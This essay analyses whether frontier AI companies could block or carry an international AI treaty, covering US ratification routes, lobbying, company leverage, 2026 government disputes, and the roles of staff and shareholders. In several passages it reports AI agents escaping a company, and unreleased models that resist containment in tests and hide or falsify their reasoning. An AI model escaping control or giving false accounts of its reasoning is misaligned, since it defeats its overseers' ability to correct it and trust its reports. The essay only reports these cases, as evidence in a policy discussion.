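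DuPont's experience suggests that even these companies might not support a treaty until they expected something worse. The prospect of an American law banning private frontier training would play the same role as the threat of new CFC rules in 1986. Calder would then have to choose between a joint project that also bound Lanting and a national ban that did not. It would have good reason to prefer the project, especially if Calder could supply something the project had to buy.

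## Could the companies block or carry an agreement?

Calder might come to prefer a joint project to a national ban, but that would matter only if Calder could affect the outcome. It takes much less power to stop an agreement than to bring one about. An American president and China both have to sign it, the Senate may have to approve it, Congress has to pass laws to carry it out, and the companies have to comply. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, the agreement would have a 33% chance overall. Calder's lobbyists would raise that to only 39% if they increased the chance of one step to 95%, but they would lower it to 8% if they cut the chance of one step to 20%.

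### How the United States could join

The president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, the treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat it. The 17 least populous states have that many senators, but less than a tenth of the country's people. If ten senators are absent, 31 can defeat the treaty.

The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by **ordinary law**, which takes a majority in each. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed this way in 1993, with a Senate vote of 61 to 38, five votes short of what a treaty would have needed. A filibuster lets 41 senators block an ordinary bill by refusing to end debate, but Congress had ruled out filibusters for trade agreements.

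An **executive agreement** may need no vote if the president already has the authority to do what it promises. The interim Intelsat agreements took effect for the United States on August 20, 1964, the day governments began signing them, because Congress had already passed the Communications Satellite Act. A president could probably set up a hotline or share testing methods this way, but could not spend money that Congress had not provided or make it a crime to train a large model. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States limits its armaments in a militarily significant way, and senators could argue that a cap on frontier AI is such a limit.

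Suppose 50 senators favor an agreement, 30 oppose it and 20 are undecided. The table shows how many of the undecided each side would have to win, ignoring the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

| Route | Votes needed in the Senate | Votes that can stop it | Undecided senators supporters need | Undecided senators opponents need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 34 | 17 | 4 |
| Ordinary law, with a filibuster | 60 | 41 | 10 | 11 |
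| Ordinary law, without one | 51 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Executive agreement | None | None | None | None |

Whichever route the president chose, binding inspection would probably need an ordinary law requiring Calder to let the inspectors in. This can take years. Congress passed the law that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty. The United States signed an agreement for wider IAEA inspections in 1998 but didn't bring it into force until 2009.

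### Where lobbying has most force

Lobbyists have the best chance of defeating an agreement if it is a treaty. In the example above, a company that could win over five undecided senators could defeat a treaty but couldn't come close to getting one approved. With an ordinary law, the same five votes would help either side about equally if there were a filibuster, and would help supporters more if there were not.

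Business support was not enough to get the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea through the US Senate. In 2012 the US Chamber of Commerce, the main oil industry group and the heads of the armed forces all wanted the Senate to approve it. By that July, 34 senators had declared their opposition, enough to block it, and the treaty never came to a vote. Opponents complained, among other things, that American companies would have to pay royalties through an international body. A senator could make the same complaint about a joint project that shared AI profits with other countries.

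A company can weaken an agreement without opposing it publicly. Calder's lobbyists could praise the treaty, then ask for the law implementing it to exempt models that a company uses only internally. Few voters would notice, and inspectors would be unable to examine the models that matter most. I think this kind of obstruction is more likely than an open campaign, at least from companies whose leaders have asked for limits.

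With an executive agreement, lobbyists would have to persuade only the president. Spending on congressional races, which gained the AI super PACs little in 2026, would help even less with a president who cannot be elected again. Personal access would matter more, and the companies have it. But a later president could cancel the agreement as easily as this one made it, so a company that wanted a lasting agreement would still need Congress.

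### What the companies could withhold

Besides lobbying, companies could withhold things that governments need, the most important of which is probably their best researchers' expertise. An inspectorate could manage with a modest number of experts, some of whom already work for governments. A joint project would need hundreds of people who have trained frontier models, and most such people work for the companies the project would displace.

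That know-how loses value quickly, though. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier without employing Calder's staff, and anyone can download some of their models. A well-funded project that failed to hire from Calder might therefore start less than a year behind. It would also have to build an experienced team, which Lanting already has, so the delay would be longer. A government in a hurry would pay a good deal to avoid that delay, but would not have to abandon the project because of it.

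**Computing power** gives more leverage to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of theirs. Data centers are easy for a government to control because they can't be hidden or moved, and the Defense Production Act lets the US government put its orders ahead of other customers'.

The companies' **weight in the stock market** could protect them from a treaty even if they did no lobbying. In late 2025 seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of leading American shares. If a treaty cut their share prices by 30% and nothing else changed, the index would fall by about 10%. Most American households own some stock, often through a pension, and many voters would blame the senators who had approved the treaty. This leverage can only help block an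 agreement. It also has limits, since falls of 10% are fairly common and a president who thought the danger was serious could accept one.

A company could threaten to **move abroad**. Altman briefly threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU over its AI Act, but leaving the United States would be much harder than leaving a foreign market. Calder would have to find a country outside the agreement with gigawatts of spare electricity, persuade its engineers to live there, and get advanced chips that the US government could refuse to license. It might also need permission to take its own model weights with it. The threat would be more believable against a US-only law than against an agreement covering most countries with large data centers.

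Finally, a government that relies on Calder's models to defend its networks or run its offices would hesitate to shut the company down, unless a competitor could take Calder's place.

### How Washington overruled companies in 2026

The Pentagon tested that point in its dispute with Anthropic early in the year. Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

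Nearly a thousand employees of those two companies signed the letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Their reasoning also applies to an international agreement. A joint project could hire a competitor if Calder alone refused to work for it, but would have nobody experienced to hire if every leading developer refused. Companies that compete so hard would struggle to keep up a joint refusal, and competition law could make it risky to organize one.

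The dispute also shows a limit to the government's power. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and look for another supplier, but the designation did not itself force Anthropic to do the work. The company listed its shares later that year at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so it could evidently afford to refuse.

In June the Commerce Department went further and ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its newest models. The company switched them off for everyone. It then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules or procedure, Axios reported. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and agreed to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-vetted partners. It released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

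Congress did not vote on either case. An official used an existing power, and one of the world's most valuable companies gave in overnight. OpenAI gave in before receiving an order. This is strong evidence that a company could not simply defy an American government determined to enforce an agreement. It is weaker evidence about training, because the government restricted only who could use finished models. It did not stop anyone from building the next one, take any weights, or make researchers work on a project they disliked.

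The same powers make it harder for a company to carry an agreement. Suppose Calder wanted to give a copy of its weights to a joint laboratory in Geneva. If the US government requires a license for a foreigner to use a model, it would surely require one for a foreign laboratory to own it. Calder could offer money and advice, but the government could block the transfer of the weights, which would be its most valuable contribution.

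A government that can overrule its companies may also prefer a national project to an international one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to get more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. One of their four scenarios is a US national project, in which Washington races to build advanced AI and tries to control its development worldwide. They rate this scenario as carrying a high risk of war, of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad political order. If Washington chose a national project, the companies' weakness against it would make sharing with rival states less likely.

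### Washington's answer to the companies

Altman and Amodei had a prominent platform at the Security Council in September 2026. France had called the meeting, and its foreign minister compared AI to the atom and said the international community must now regulate it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure, ABC News reported. He offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits but no say in decisions about it.

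Kratsios had told the Council a year earlier that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralized control of AI, according to Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump*. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. His answer in September was essentially the same, although AI agents had since escaped from a leading American company and the heads of two such companies had come to the UN to ask for safeguards.

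Three days after the Council met, President Trump said more bluntly that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to a hoax. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him ruling out combined efforts with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

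Yet Washington has also made China some narrow offers. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to disclose.

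In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping on November 19, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

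Exchanging test methods would count only as shared standards, and a hotline would not impose any limits. Neither government has agreed to let the other inspect a training run, and Washington has excluded from the talks the chips it could offer in return. But the governments, which had no regular talks about AI incidents before, now have a place to hold them. If they ever negotiate an inspectorate, they may well start there.

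It is hard to tell whether the companies contributed to these offers. Stan reported that in September Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed rogue AI agents and the use of AI in cyber and biological attacks. The agents that escaped that summer were OpenAI's, so the company's accidents may have influenced the agenda more than its chief executive's speeches did.

This suggests that companies could sponsor an agreement better by showing officials what their models can do than by asking for one. They know things about their strongest models that governments do not. Calder could invite American officials, and with their permission Chinese ones, to watch an old model escape from a test environment. Officials who have watched that happen may take inspection more seriously than those who have only heard a speech. This would give Calder no votes, but it could affect whether the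 president signs, which has so far looked like the step least likely to succeed. If the chance of that were only 2%, the agreement would have only a 2% chance even if the other four steps were certain to succeed.

The companies could also prepare for an agreement under a different president. Transformer argued in 2025 that other countries could lay the groundwork for a later American administration, though concrete action ultimately needs the United States. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the means to stop dangerous AI work, before anyone agrees to use it. Companies could pay for much of the research into verification and test the methods in their own data centers. However, the next presidential term begins in January 2029, and several of the people asking for an agreement think AGI could arrive by then.

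### Leaders, staff and shareholders

Calder's chief executive might support an agreement that her engineers or investors would resist, or oppose one that they wanted. The people who could offer a company's support are often different from those who could withdraw it.

**Leaders** decide what a company asks for in public and what its lobbyists ask for in private. Anthropic's leaders are unusually free to make these decisions. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote before a company sells substantially all of its assets, and handing its models to a joint project for payment could count as such a sale. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, so they could probably approve the sale without any other shareholder. OpenAI's leaders would find it harder to get approval, because no single shareholder held a majority after the company's 2025 restructuring.

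Many **employees** at both companies seem more alarmed than their leaders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. According to these sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

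Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

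Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what most staff think, especially since worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Employees have also disagreed in public. In 2025 Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that racing to superintelligence before knowing how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that "I wish we could coordinate to not do that". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought it would be better if nobody were building AGI, but did not expect that to happen. Jerry Tworek, then also at OpenAI, described colleagues who all believed that "AGI should have been built yesterday". Transformer collected all three remarks in the same week.

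The companies have discussed keeping their strongest models for internal use. This might satisfy employees who mainly fear the models' release, but it would make an agreement harder to enforce, because tests before release would miss those models. Other countries would lose access to the best models and know less about them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is a good argument for inspecting training as well as releases.

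**Shareholders** have the most to lose from an agreement but few direct ways to stop it. Anthropic's public investors can't outvote the founders. OpenAI's investors have more influence while the company is losing money, because they can refuse to provide more funding. Alphabet earns enough from advertising to ignore such pressure, but its founders control the votes and would have to accept the loss from an agreement.

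### Who could halt a company's support

Employees have already forced a board to reverse a decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, which he did within five days. They wanted to keep their chief executive and, in many cases, to protect a planned sale of their own shares. The episode is the clearest evidence that a frontier company can't function against the wishes of its staff, but it also shows that staff don't always use their power to slow AI down.

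Smaller protests have worked too, though not always for long. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that promise in 2025, and a year later it was reportedly negotiating for the work that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI employees helped get the company to change its position in Illinois and Brockman to decide against giving a second $25 million to Leading the Future. In each case employees stopped something their leaders were doing, and it would be much harder to get leaders to begin something as costly as a joint project.

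Resignations are a less reliable form of pressure. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September drew public attention to the danger, but he gave up his influence inside the company when he left. Suppose Calder has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom want an international agreement. If half of the supporters resign in protest, their share of the remaining researchers falls from 30% to about 18%. The protest could still succeed if the people who left were hard to replace, or if they went to work for an inspectorate that needed them. A threat to resign together would probably achieve more than separate departures, because Calder could still avoid the loss by changing its policy.

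Employees are often also shareholders. A researcher with $5 million of Calder stock can afford to quit over her conscience, but she would lose $2.5 million if a treaty halved the share price. She might sign a letter in favor of inspection, which would leave most of her wealth intact, but hesitate to support a joint project. Governments could reduce this conflict of interest by letting researchers exchange their shares for a stake in the project, though this would add to its cost.

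How much each of these groups matters depends on what the agreement requires. For inspection, the leaders' support would probably be enough within the company, since inspectors need access that a chief executive can order and a law can compel. Calder's staff would stay in their jobs, and many of them want the checks. For a joint project, her researchers would have to agree too. If she promised 300 of them and 180 refused to go, the project would receive 120, perhaps without the ones who knew the most. Governments would therefore have to negotiate with the researchers about pay, travel and the freedom to publish, as well as with the companies.
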